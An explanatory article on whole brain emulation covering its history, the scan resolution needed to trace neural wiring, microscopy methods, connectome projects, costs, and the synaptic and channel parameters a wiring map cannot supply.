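# Brain Emulation as a Route to Machine General Intelligence: How Fine a Scan It Needs and What It Would Reveal About Human Values

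## What brain emulation is and why it was proposed

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a brain into a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning the structure of one particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original when it runs. The informal name is uploading, and the resulting mind is an upload. Nobody has done this for a human or mouse brain. The proposal matters to the study of machine general intelligence (a machine with roughly a person's breadth of ability) because it offers a way to build such a machine without first working out what intelligence is.

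The "whole" in "whole-brain emulation" has no agreed meaning. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. A model that reproduces only some parts or functions is a partial emulation.

### The biology a copy would have to reproduce

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a fibre called the axon that sends them on. At rest, the inside of the cell is electrically negative. A stimulus lets positive ions in, and if the voltage rises to about −55 millivolts, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called an action potential, or spike, down the axon (Dana Foundation, 2023, a fact sheet for schools). At the far end, the spike releases chemicals called neurotransmitters,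 which cross a small gap and attach to receptors on the next neuron. This junction is called a synapse. Glutamate is the main neurotransmitter that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and GABA is the main one that makes it less likely.

Brains also use chemical signals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine, which act over longer periods than ordinary synaptic signals and on many neurons at once. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, a 2025 review, links them to mood, attention and the perception of pain. The same wiring can therefore respond differently to the same input, depending on the levels of these chemicals.

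The wiring itself changes with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Bursts of high-frequency activity can strengthen a synapse for a long time afterwards, while certain patterns of low-frequency activity weaken it. *A Narrative Review of Synaptic Transmission* calls these effects long-term potentiation and long-term depression. According to *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, synapses in the parts of the cortex that process the senses change only when acetylcholine, another neuromodulator, is present. A copy that reproduced every synapse without the rules for changing them might keep a person's old memories but would have trouble forming new ones.

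The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put about 16 billion of these in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that four brains show only that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women used the same counting method and gave an average between 61 and 73 billion, a range that does not overlap with the men's. No one has explained the difference, but it is tolerable for anyone planning an emulation because it changes the size of the job by a factor of less than two.

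Synapses are far more numerous than neurons, and estimates of their number are less precise. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the most precise count they give is 164 trillion, plus or minus 17%, for the neocortex (the layered outer sheet that makes up most of the cortex). *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives an average of around 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron. Most neurons are quiet at any given moment. Recordings from human patients typically show neurons in the cortex and hippocampus firing between 0.5 and 4 spikes per second, rising to perhaps 10 or 20 in some cortical neurons during a task.

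### Emulation and simulation

The term emulation comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another. It reproduces the other machine's processor and memory but not the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains and distinguish it from simulation, which they use to mean mimicking only the outward results.

They also define the distinction mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, and let I be its inputs. The system moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces an output by a second rule g, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as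 f when each state of the model is paired with one state of the original. An emulation's outputs match because its inner workings match, while a mere simulation could match the outputs through the choice of G alone.

This standard, taken strictly, is too hard for a brain emulation to meet. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a weaker standard, which requires only that the emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Real brains work despite that noise, so such an emulation would do something the original might equally well have done.

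Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on everything one person wrote in a diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the stored trace, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

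A much fuller record would have the same problem. Sandberg and Bostrom consider rebuilding a person from a lifetime's recording of experiences and actions, which they estimate at less than 2 × 10^14 bits. They compare this with the brain's synaptic strengths, of which there are at least 10^14, spread among some 10^22 possible connections between neurons. If the wiring had no regularities to exploit, specifying the location of each synapse would take about 27 bits, and the total would be more than ten times the size of the recording. Real wiring does have regularities, so the true shortfall is smaller, but much of any life recording would also describe things other than the person, such as the weather and other people.

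The distinction applies to a current project. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted open questions about its usefulness and feasibility. This kind of training rewards a model for matching recordings. Unless its builders also constrain its internal workings, the model can succeed as a simulation but provide little evidence about whether the causes of its behavior match those in the brain.

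A model can be an emulation without being an accurate one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate question, to be measured by comparing the model's predictions with the biological brain. A crude emulation with the right kind of internal structure could predict behaviour less accurately than a polished imitation.

### Scanning, converting and running

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three capabilities: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running the model. Bostrom later described the procedure in an article for The Conversation. Technicians freeze or vitrify a brain (cool it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices and pass them under an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software traces the neurons through the slices and extracts a map of their connections, called a connectome. Researchers then combine the map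 with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the combined model on a large enough computer.

The middle step is harder than it may seem, because the model needs a number for how strongly each synapse acts, and a picture of the synapse doesn't directly provide one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore add a stage before the scan, in which researchers record the activity of the living brain. Researchers can use some of these recordings to help set the model's parameters and hold back others to test it.

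Running the model also requires some kind of body, because a brain without one receives no input and has nothing to act on. Software has to turn light, sound and chemical signals from the body into activity in the model, and turn the model's activity back into movement or speech. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay on the social effects of the technology, expected an upload with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide. He thought that even crude fingers, with eyes or ears, might be enough for it to find life worth living and earn a wage by writing novels or doing mathematics. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly assume that accurate behaviour requires the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it, though nobody has built a system that could test either view.

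### From Moravec to *Superintelligence*

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts. For decades afterwards, it appeared mostly in science fiction and philosophers' thought experiments. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised a technical version in *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a patient who lies awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models them. The surgeon adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living tissue almost perfectly. The patient can press a button to let the program stand in for the tissue, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes that layer and moves on to the next, until the skull is empty and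 the mind is running on a computer.

Moravec's surgeon has "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", which later writers try to do without. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle published what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis of the problem. He focused on electron microscopes and image processing, and predicted a full analysis of the human brain's cellular wiring within a few decades. Hanson's 1994 essay starts from the possibility that artificial intelligence is one of the hardest design problems people will ever face. If so, computers with the power of a brain would arrive well before anyone could program them to think, and uploads would come first. Most of the essay is about the economic effects of being able to copy a skilled worker as cheaply as a file.

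The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The roadmap describes itself as a first draft, intended as a plan that experiments could prove wrong, with its untested assumptions listed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to emulation as one of several possible routes to machines that greatly exceed human ability. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, lists the technologies this route needs as scanning, translation and simulation, so the basic plan had not changed. The field has stayed small; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

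People want brain emulation for different reasons. Neuroscientists want a brain they can experiment on freely, clinicians want a quick way to test treatments, and some people hope for backup copies of themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention the hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values.

### Copying instead of understanding

Emulation looked like a route to general intelligence, and more than a tool for neuroscience, because it seemed possible without understanding how intelligence works. Human brains are physical objects and they are generally intelligent, so general intelligence is physically possible. If a brain's behaviour follows from its parts and how they affect one another, then a computer that reproduces the parts and those effects will behave as the brain does, even if nobody can explain why the brain is intelligent. Hanson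 compares this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. An engineer who knows the language a program was written in can port it without understanding the program. Bostrom says in The Conversation that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, emulation requires a database of all the necessary low-level facts about one brain, and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. These take the place of a theory of how the brain works. For example, if synchronised oscillations turn out to be how a brain binds separate features into one concept, the builders of an emulation would not need to know this, because an accurate model of the neurons would oscillate anyway. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom also saw a practical advantage in emulation, which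 had a well-defined goal and measurable progress, whereas artificial intelligence had no clear metric of how far off success was.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it mostly shifts the need for understanding from the whole brain to its parts. Somebody still has to know how a synapse works to write down its rule, and which of a cell's thousands of ingredients belong in the database. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", both to pick out the relevant data and to test the result, but they deny that anyone needs a theory of the whole brain.

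Brain emulation also depends on two other premises. The first is that the relevant detail can be measured, which requires a scale below which the brain's fine workings can be summarised rather than tracked individually. Lasers have such a scale, so engineers can predict a laser's behaviour without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains resemble turbulence in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible by Sandberg and Bostrom's own account. The second premise is that people can build a computer able to run the model. Brain activity might be computable in principle but require more computation than anyone will ever have, and the amount required grows steeply as the model moves from whole neurons towards molecules.

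Feasibility therefore depends on how much detail a copy needs. The level of detail also affects what kind of mind results, since an imperfect copy could reason well but want the wrong things. Hanson expected nearly accurate copies to fail on matters such as the hormonal regulation of emotions. Bostrom thought it likely that a cruder technique would arrive before a perfect one and yield "a distorted human-ish mind".

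A good enough copy of a person's brain would contain the person's values, which Hanson defines broadly as "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc." But emulation was attractive because its builders need not understand what they copy, so they could succeed completely without learning anything about what the person values or how the person came to value it.

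## How fine the scan must be to trace the wiring

A scan must resolve the thinnest parts of a neuron to show which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli and colleagues put the width of a synapse at 200 to 800 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), but the gap between the two cells is only 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs joined to a dendrite by a narrow neck, and the narrowest necks are also about 50 nanometres across.

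A scan divides tissue into small cubes called voxels and typically records one shade of grey for each. If the voxels were 50 nanometres wide, most of those along a thin axon would also include part of a neighbouring cell, blurring the boundary between them. At 20 nanometres, two or three voxels fit across the axon, and at 10 nanometres, five do. The synaptic gap spans about one voxel at 20 nanometres and two or three at 10. Researchers who map connectomes therefore usually ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres. Even these are too coarse to show gap junctions, where current passes directly between two neurons across a space of about 2 nanometres.

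An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart sideways or 550 nanometres apart in depth. To see finer detail, researchers either use electrons or X-rays instead of visible light, or swell the tissue before they photograph it.

### How small errors add up along an axon

Tracing an axon means recognising the same cell in one image after another. An axon that runs straight through a stack of images 20 nanometres apart crosses 50,000 of them in a single millimetre. If the tracing goes wrong at random, once every 50,000 images on average, the chance of following the axon correctly through n images is about e^(−n/50,000). That is 37% for one millimetre and less than 1% for five.

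The human brain is about 167 millimetres long, and some axons run much further than a millimetre. At a rate of about one error per millimetre, tracing an axon across 100 millimetres would produce about 100 errors. For a 90% chance of tracing it without a mistake, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 47 million images.

The damage a tracing error does depends on where it occurs. A split error cuts one neuron into pieces, so the synapses beyond the cut are no longer assigned to that neuron. A split in a spine neck disconnects one synapse, but a split near the start of a long axon can disconnect thousands. A merge error joins two neurons, so the synapses of one appear to belong to the other.

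Many errors begin with the images. Sections tear or go missing, and neighbouring images may not line up. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best alignment software leaves genuine misalignments in as few as 0.06% of image pairs. At that rate, one millimetre of axon would still have 30 misalignments, although tracing software can follow a cell across some of them.

### Electron microscopy

Nearly all existing maps at this resolution come from electron microscopes. To prepare a brain, technicians pump chemicals through it to preserve its structure, then remove it and cut it into blocks. They stain the blocks with osmium or another heavy metal, which binds to cell membranes and makes them stand out under an electron beam.

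Each way of imaging a block involves a compromise. Transmission electron microscopy passes a beam through sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. It gives very sharp images, but its depth resolution is no finer than the section's thickness. In scanning electron microscopy, the beam scans the surface of the block, and the instrument then removes a thin layer to expose the next surface. A diamond knife removes 25 to 100 nanometres at a time. A focused ion beam removes only 5 to 20 nanometres, which is fine enough for cubic voxels of the required size, but it is slower over large areas and can leave the surface uneven.

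Both of these scanning techniques destroy each layer before anyone has checked the whole map. Technicians can instead cut all the sections first and collect them on tape or a silicon wafer, so that they can image a region again if the first attempt fails. This would help considerably in copying a particular person, since there is only one brain to scan.

Manufacturers split the electron beam to scan faster. The most advanced machines use 91 beams and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Their average over round-the-clock operation, including time for maintenance and changing samples, is between 100 and 200 million voxels a second.

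Software then lines up the images, and neural networks decide which voxels belong to the same cell. People proofread the results, correcting the splits and merges. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it takes about 40 hours to proofread just the local part of the axon of one pyramidal neuron, a large and common cell type in the mouse cortex. At $10 an hour, that costs $400.

Proofreading was long the largest expense, at more than 95% of a project's total cost by a 2023 estimate, but automation has improved quickly since then. In 2025 Google researchers described PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways of assembling a neuron's fragments and uses a second model to evaluate which result has a plausible shape. It raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. The same gain on the axons that take 40 hours to proofread would cut the time to about half an hour each. Zanichelli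 and colleagues now expect proofreading to cost about as much as imaging for volumes of around a cubic millimetre.

Laboratories routinely get good results from samples a millimetre thick, but larger brains are harder to cut into smooth slices of that thickness. An axon crossing 100 millimetres of human brain could pass through about 100 such cuts, and tissue lost at any of them could break the trace. Electron microscopy also does not show most of the molecules that affect how a synapse behaves.

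### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve it. Technicians fix a slice of brain, soak it in chemicals that form a gel throughout the tissue, and treat it to loosen its proteins. When they add water, the gel swells and moves the proteins farther apart. The first version, in 2015, resolved details of about 70 nanometres. Technicians can enlarge the tissue further by repeating the process with another gel. A sixteen-fold expansion makes a 50-nanometre axon 800 nanometres wide, which a light microscope can easily resolve.

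LICONN, a version published in 2025, uses this degree of expansion and a dye that labels proteins throughout the tissue. It resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. Its developers imaged mouse cortex with a standard microscope, traced the neurons with software designed for electron microscopy and proofread the traces by hand. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the result was about as accurate as the best electron microscopy. LICONN can also label chosen molecules in the same images. Its weak point is depth resolution. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres thick, so two of them lying one above the other would be hard to separate.

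LICONN is also slow. The microscope recorded about 17 million voxels a second and took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that pace, one microscope would need about 890,000 years for a human brain. The limit comes mostly from the microscope, which could be swapped for a faster one because LICONN's tissue preparation works with any light microscope. One faster design, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second and costs $175,000 to $250,000, compared with $0.5 million to $10 million for an advanced electron microscope. It has imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but far too coarsely to trace the wiring. Combining its speed with LICONN's resolution would make expansion microscopy a serious competitor to electron microscopy, if the gel also swells evenly across large pieces of tissue, since uneven swelling distorts the map.

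Expansion microscopy can also help researchers recover from tracing errors. They can use viruses to give neurons genes for different combinations of marker proteins, so that each neuron's combination acts as a barcode. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is missing. The research organisation E11 Bio tested this in the mouse hippocampus with 18 proteins. Automatic tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single colour, and the software could match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

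Barcodes can be useful without being unique. If 25 proteins could each be present or absent, they would give 2^25, or about 34 million, combinations. Some 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each combination, but a fragment's position would help show which neuron it came from. Getting the genes into the cells is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus, injected into the bloodstream, that reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need the treatment before death.

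### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, which reduces the need for cutting. Technicians stain or freeze a sample and place it in the beam of a synchrotron, a large machine that produces very bright X-rays. A computer combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional image, in which software and proofreaders can trace the cells much as they do in electron microscopy. The sample stays intact, so researchers can examine it again by another method.

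Resolution has been the main difficulty. One technique achieved better than 100 nanometres across a block of 0.3 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre. In 2023, Bosch and colleagues reached better than 40 nanometres and resolved individual synapses, but they needed extremely cold samples and resins that withstand radiation. Even 40 nanometres is close to the width of the thinnest axons, which leaves little margin for tracing them through crowded tissue. Finer images require larger doses of X-rays, which damage the sample. The theoretical limit for frozen tissue is about 10 nanometres.

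X-rays could produce a coarser map of a whole human brain much sooner. SYNAPSE, a collaboration among synchrotrons in Asia and Australia, plans one at 300 nanometres and has imaged tissue at a cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, a single machine would take a little over two years to image a human brain. But a 300-nanometre voxel has 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre one, so a 10-nanometre scan recording the same number of voxels per minute would take about 62,000 years. The planned map would show cells and long-range connections but not individual synapses.

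### Why a living brain is out of reach

All of these methods require a dead brain, because the technician has to slice it, swell it in a gel or expose it to damaging radiation. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is safe for living people, but a typical scan has voxels about a millimetre wide. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 150 million synapses, according to ScienceBlog's *Harvard and Google Collaborate to Create Largest 3D Map of Human Brain*. A millimetre-wide voxel is 100,000 times as wide as a 10-nanometre one, so even if an MRI scanner's voxels were a tenth as wide, they would still be 10,000 times too wide.

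Light can show single cells in a living brain, but tissue scatters it. Zanichelli and colleagues put the depth limit for cellular detail at about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and the human brain is about 140 millimetres wide. Electrodes can reach deeper, but in recent operations on patients, a single probe recorded at most about 100 neurons at once. Electrodes also measure when neurons fire, which doesn't directly show how the neurons are connected.

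### The size of a human scan

An adult human brain has a volume of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would contain 1.2 × 10^21 voxels 10 nanometres on a side, since each cubic millimetre contains 10^15. A microscope that recorded 200 million voxels a second would take 6 × 10^12 seconds, or about 190,000 years, to scan the whole brain.

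Finishing in ten years would therefore take about 19,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 30,000. Each microscope would then have to image roughly 130 million voxels a second, which is within the range of current machines.

The total depends heavily on voxel size, because doubling the width of each voxel cuts the number of voxels by a factor of eight. The figures below assume 200 million voxels a second and two bytes per voxel.

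| Voxel width | Voxels in a human brain | Years for one microscope | Data | Finest wiring that such voxels could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 1.2 × 10^21 | 190,000 | 2.4 zettabytes | Thinnest axons and the synaptic gap |
| 20 nm | 1.5 × 10^20 | 24,000 | 0.3 zettabytes | Thinnest axons, with little margin |
| 50 nm | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1,500 | 19 exabytes | Thicker axons only |
| 300 nm | 4.4 × 10^16 | 7 | 0.09 exabytes | Large axons and bundles of axons |

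Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a scan of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), depending on brain volume. They allow two bytes for each voxel. Using one byte, which can record 256 shades of grey, would halve the total.

Storing this much data looks easier than collecting it. One estimate put all the digital storage in the world at 16 zettabytes in 2025. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the later tracing, which would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes. A scan completed in one year would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression and 5 afterwards. Experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider can generate about 8,000 terabits a second of raw data, most of which the detectors filter out immediately.

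A mouse brain would be far easier to scan. Its volume is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty 91-beam microscopes would need about four years to scan it, though nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at that resolution. The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping one with current methods would take "decades or centuries". The estimates are compatible if the longer one assumes fewer microscopes, since two would need 40 years for imaging alone.

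### What researchers have mapped so far

The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers traced every neuron by hand. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain in *Nature*, with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. FlyWire combined AI tracing with proofreading by scientists and trained volunteers.

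That map did not include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, but two maps published in 2026 do. In June, AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reported that a team led from Harvard and Princeton had mapped the entire central nervous system of an adult fly. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of the male central nervous system in *Cell*, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025), lists 166,691 neurons, all proofread, in 11,691 types. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male map the largest brain map to date.

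The male fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by one of the laboratories involved. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron.

The first whole-brain map of a vertebrate is nearly as large and is still unfinished. *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project page from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, describes a map of about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish. The team recorded the fish's brain activity before slicing the brain, so researchers can compare each neuron's firing with its connections. Janelia expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years, again about half an hour per neuron. Meanwhile, it is giving laboratories access to drafts on condition that they submit no papers or preprints based on them before December 2027.

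In mammals, the finished work covers much smaller fractions of the brain. The MICrONS consortium has mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software detected. The researchers first recorded activity in this tissue while the mouse watched short video clips (Princeton University, 2025). By January 2025 they had proofread only about 1,700 of the tissue's axons.

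The next mouse maps are meant to be ten times larger. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), a summary of a grant to Harvard, describes a plan to image 10 cubic millimetres in and around the hippocampus, which may produce tens of petabytes of data (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte). A team led by the Allen Institute plans to image up to the same volume, about 2% of a mouse brain, in circuits that link the cortex with deeper regions. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues described both projects as under way, although changes in government funding priorities appeared to have affected the Harvard one.

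The largest human sample at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre. A surgeon removed it from a patient's temporal cortex during an operation for epilepsy. ScienceBlog reports that it contains 57,000 cells and that imaging it produced 1,400 terabytes of data. About 16,000 of the cells are neurons, and the original release included only 104 that people had proofread. The sample is roughly 0.00009% of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007% in one place, which would fit a large brain, and 0.000001% in another, which is too low by a factor of more than 80. Scaling up the sample's data to a whole brain gives about 1.6 zettabytes, reasonably close to the estimate from counting voxels.

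The human sample also shows that software would have to do almost all of the proofreading for a full map. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Even at half an hour per neuron, as in the fly and the fish, the work would occupy more than 20 million people for a year.

### The cost of each neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of preparing, scanning, tracing and proofreading one neuron, in 2025 dollars, has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short companion to their report, projects that the cost will approach $1 per neuron by 2030. Its budgets of $1 billion for a mouse map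 and $100 billion for a human one would require costs of about $14 and $1.20 per neuron, respectively.

The trend comes from animals with small neurons, so it may understate the cost for mammals. Proofreading a mouse pyramidal neuron can cost $400, while the total cost for a zebrafish neuron is $100. Imaging costs also depend on volume, and a human brain has about 14 billion 10-nanometre voxels for every neuron. An electron microscope would take 70 seconds to image these, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running one costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Imaging alone would then cost $19 to $97 per neuron. A facility with thousands of microscopes would probably pay less per hour for each one, but even if proofreading were free, it would have to cut imaging costs at least twentyfold to reach $1 per neuron.

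## What a wiring map leaves out

To turn a finished connectome into a running model, researchers need an equation for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and values for the model's functional parameters, the numbers that go into the equation. A wiring map supplies few of these values directly.

### From a map to a running model

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest equations for a neuron that fires spikes. It treats the cell's membrane as a circuit that stores charge and gradually leaks it:

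τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

V is the voltage across the membrane, t is time, and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to without input. I is the current flowing in from synapses, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how far a given current moves the voltage. The time constant τ (tau) measures how slowly the charge leaks away. Without any current, the difference between V and V_rest shrinks to about 37% of its starting value after a time τ. When V reaches a threshold, V_th, the model records a spike and returns V to a reset value, V_reset.

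In a network, the current into neuron i is a sum over the neurons that connect to it: I_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j(t). Here s_j(t) is the brief pulse that follows each spike of neuron j, and w_ij is the strength of j's connection to i, which is positive if j excites i and negative if j inhibits i. A wiring map shows which w_ij are zero, but the values of the others have to come from somewhere else, as do τ, R and the three voltages for every cell. A model of the fruit fly brain mapped by FlyWire would need about 700,000 numbers for its neurons and another 50 million for its synapses, at one per synapse.

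Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B through one excitatory synapse, and A fires every 10 milliseconds. B rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −55 and resets to −70, so it has to rise 15 millivolts to fire. B's time constant is 20 milliseconds, so 61% of any rise remains when A's next spike arrives. For simplicity, each spike raises B's voltage instantly by a fixed amount. The table gives B's voltage above rest, in millivolts, just after each of A's first four spikes.

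| Rise per spike | Spike 1 | Spike 2 | Spike 3 | Spike 4 | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mV | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 11.0 | Never fires |
| 7 mV | 7.0 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 15.4 | Fires on every fourth spike |

If each spike from A raises B's voltage by 5 millivolts, the leak cancels the input before B reaches its threshold, and the voltage never gets more than 12.7 millivolts above rest. B would fire on every fifth spike if its time constant were 40 milliseconds instead of 20. If the synapse were inhibitory, A's spikes would make B less likely to fire. The wiring map is the same in all these cases.

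### Sign and strength

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on its neurotransmitter and on the receptors of the cell that receives it. In the mouse cortex, a synapse's position is a good clue to which it does. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, the paper that introduced LICONN, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) labelled one protein found at excitatory synapses and another found at inhibitory ones. On the dendrites they examined, about 96% of spine heads carried only the excitatory protein, while about 94% of the synapses on the dendrite's shaft carried the inhibitory one. Someone with only an electron microscope image could therefore guess correctly for most synapses on such dendrites.

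Strength is harder to judge because synapses differ greatly. The postsynaptic density is the patch of proteins that holds the receiving cell's receptors in place. Its area varies about 70-fold among synapses in the hippocampus, according to *Illuminating Relationships Between the Pre- and Post-synapse*. Neuroscientists had long assumed that larger synapses were stronger, but earlier studies had not measured size and strength well enough in the same cortical synapses to confirm it.

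Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) supplied the missing measurement in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, finding that the strength of synapses rose in proportion to their size. The University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* describes the procedure. The team kept thin slices of mouse brain alive and inserted glass electrodes into two neighbouring neurons. They made one neuron fire, measured the response in the other, and filled both with dye. They marked every place where the two cells appeared to touch under a light microscope, then used an electron microscope to find and measure the real synapses among them.

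*Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, gives more detail. The researchers recorded 59 connected pairs of neurons, but only ten met their standards for both the recording and the anatomy. The average response in these ten pairs ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 millivolts and had a correlation of 0.73 with the total area of the pair's postsynaptic densities. With so few pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to above 0.9. The measured responses are far smaller than the 5 and 7 millivolts in the example above, so a real cortical neuron needs many inputs close together before it fires.

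A rule based on size would therefore give a useful first estimate of each connection's strength, but with large individual errors. The rule might also have to differ between types of cell. The ten pairs were all pyramidal neurons from the upper layers of one area of the mouse cortex. Schuhknecht also analysed four connections from pyramidal cells to inhibitory neurons, which had an average response of 1.42 millivolts, compared with 0.60 for 48 connections between pyramidal cells. The team reconstructed the synapses of only one connection to an inhibitory neuron, too few to show whether synapses of the same size are equally strong on both types of cell.

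Synapses are also unreliable. A spike releases packets of neurotransmitter only some of the time, and the thesis puts the average chance at each release site at about one half. Holler and colleagues found at least 2.7 release sites per synapse on average, so the same synapse can release no packets after one spike and several after the next. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reviews earlier work that attributed most of a 20-fold variation in response to differences in release probability. In the thesis, larger synapses tended to have higher release probabilities, which may partly explain why size predicts strength.

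### Channels, electrical junctions, peptides and glia

A neuron's threshold and time constant depend on its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. The leaky integrate-and-fire model summarises the channels' effects in a few numbers and cannot produce some common patterns, such as bursts of spikes. The Hodgkin–Huxley model represents sodium and potassium channels explicitly, so it requires data on how many there are and how quickly they open and close.

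Electron microscopy reveals little about ion channels. Researchers can instead identify a cell's type from its shape or a marker protein, then fill in its channel properties with measurements from living cells of the same type. They make these measurements by patch clamping, which means sealing a fine glass pipette to a cell to control and record its voltage. The result is an average for the type, so it misses any way one person's neurons differ from that average.

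Gap junctions, the electrical connections between cells, require another term in the equation. A junction between cells i and j passes a current of g(V_j − V_i) into cell i, where g is the junction's conductance. Tavakoli and colleagues located gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of supporting cell, by labelling the protein connexin-43. These junctions were slightly more common than inhibitory synapses in the volumes they examined. Gap junctions between neurons mostly use other proteins, so mapping them would require different antibodies, and g would still be unknown.

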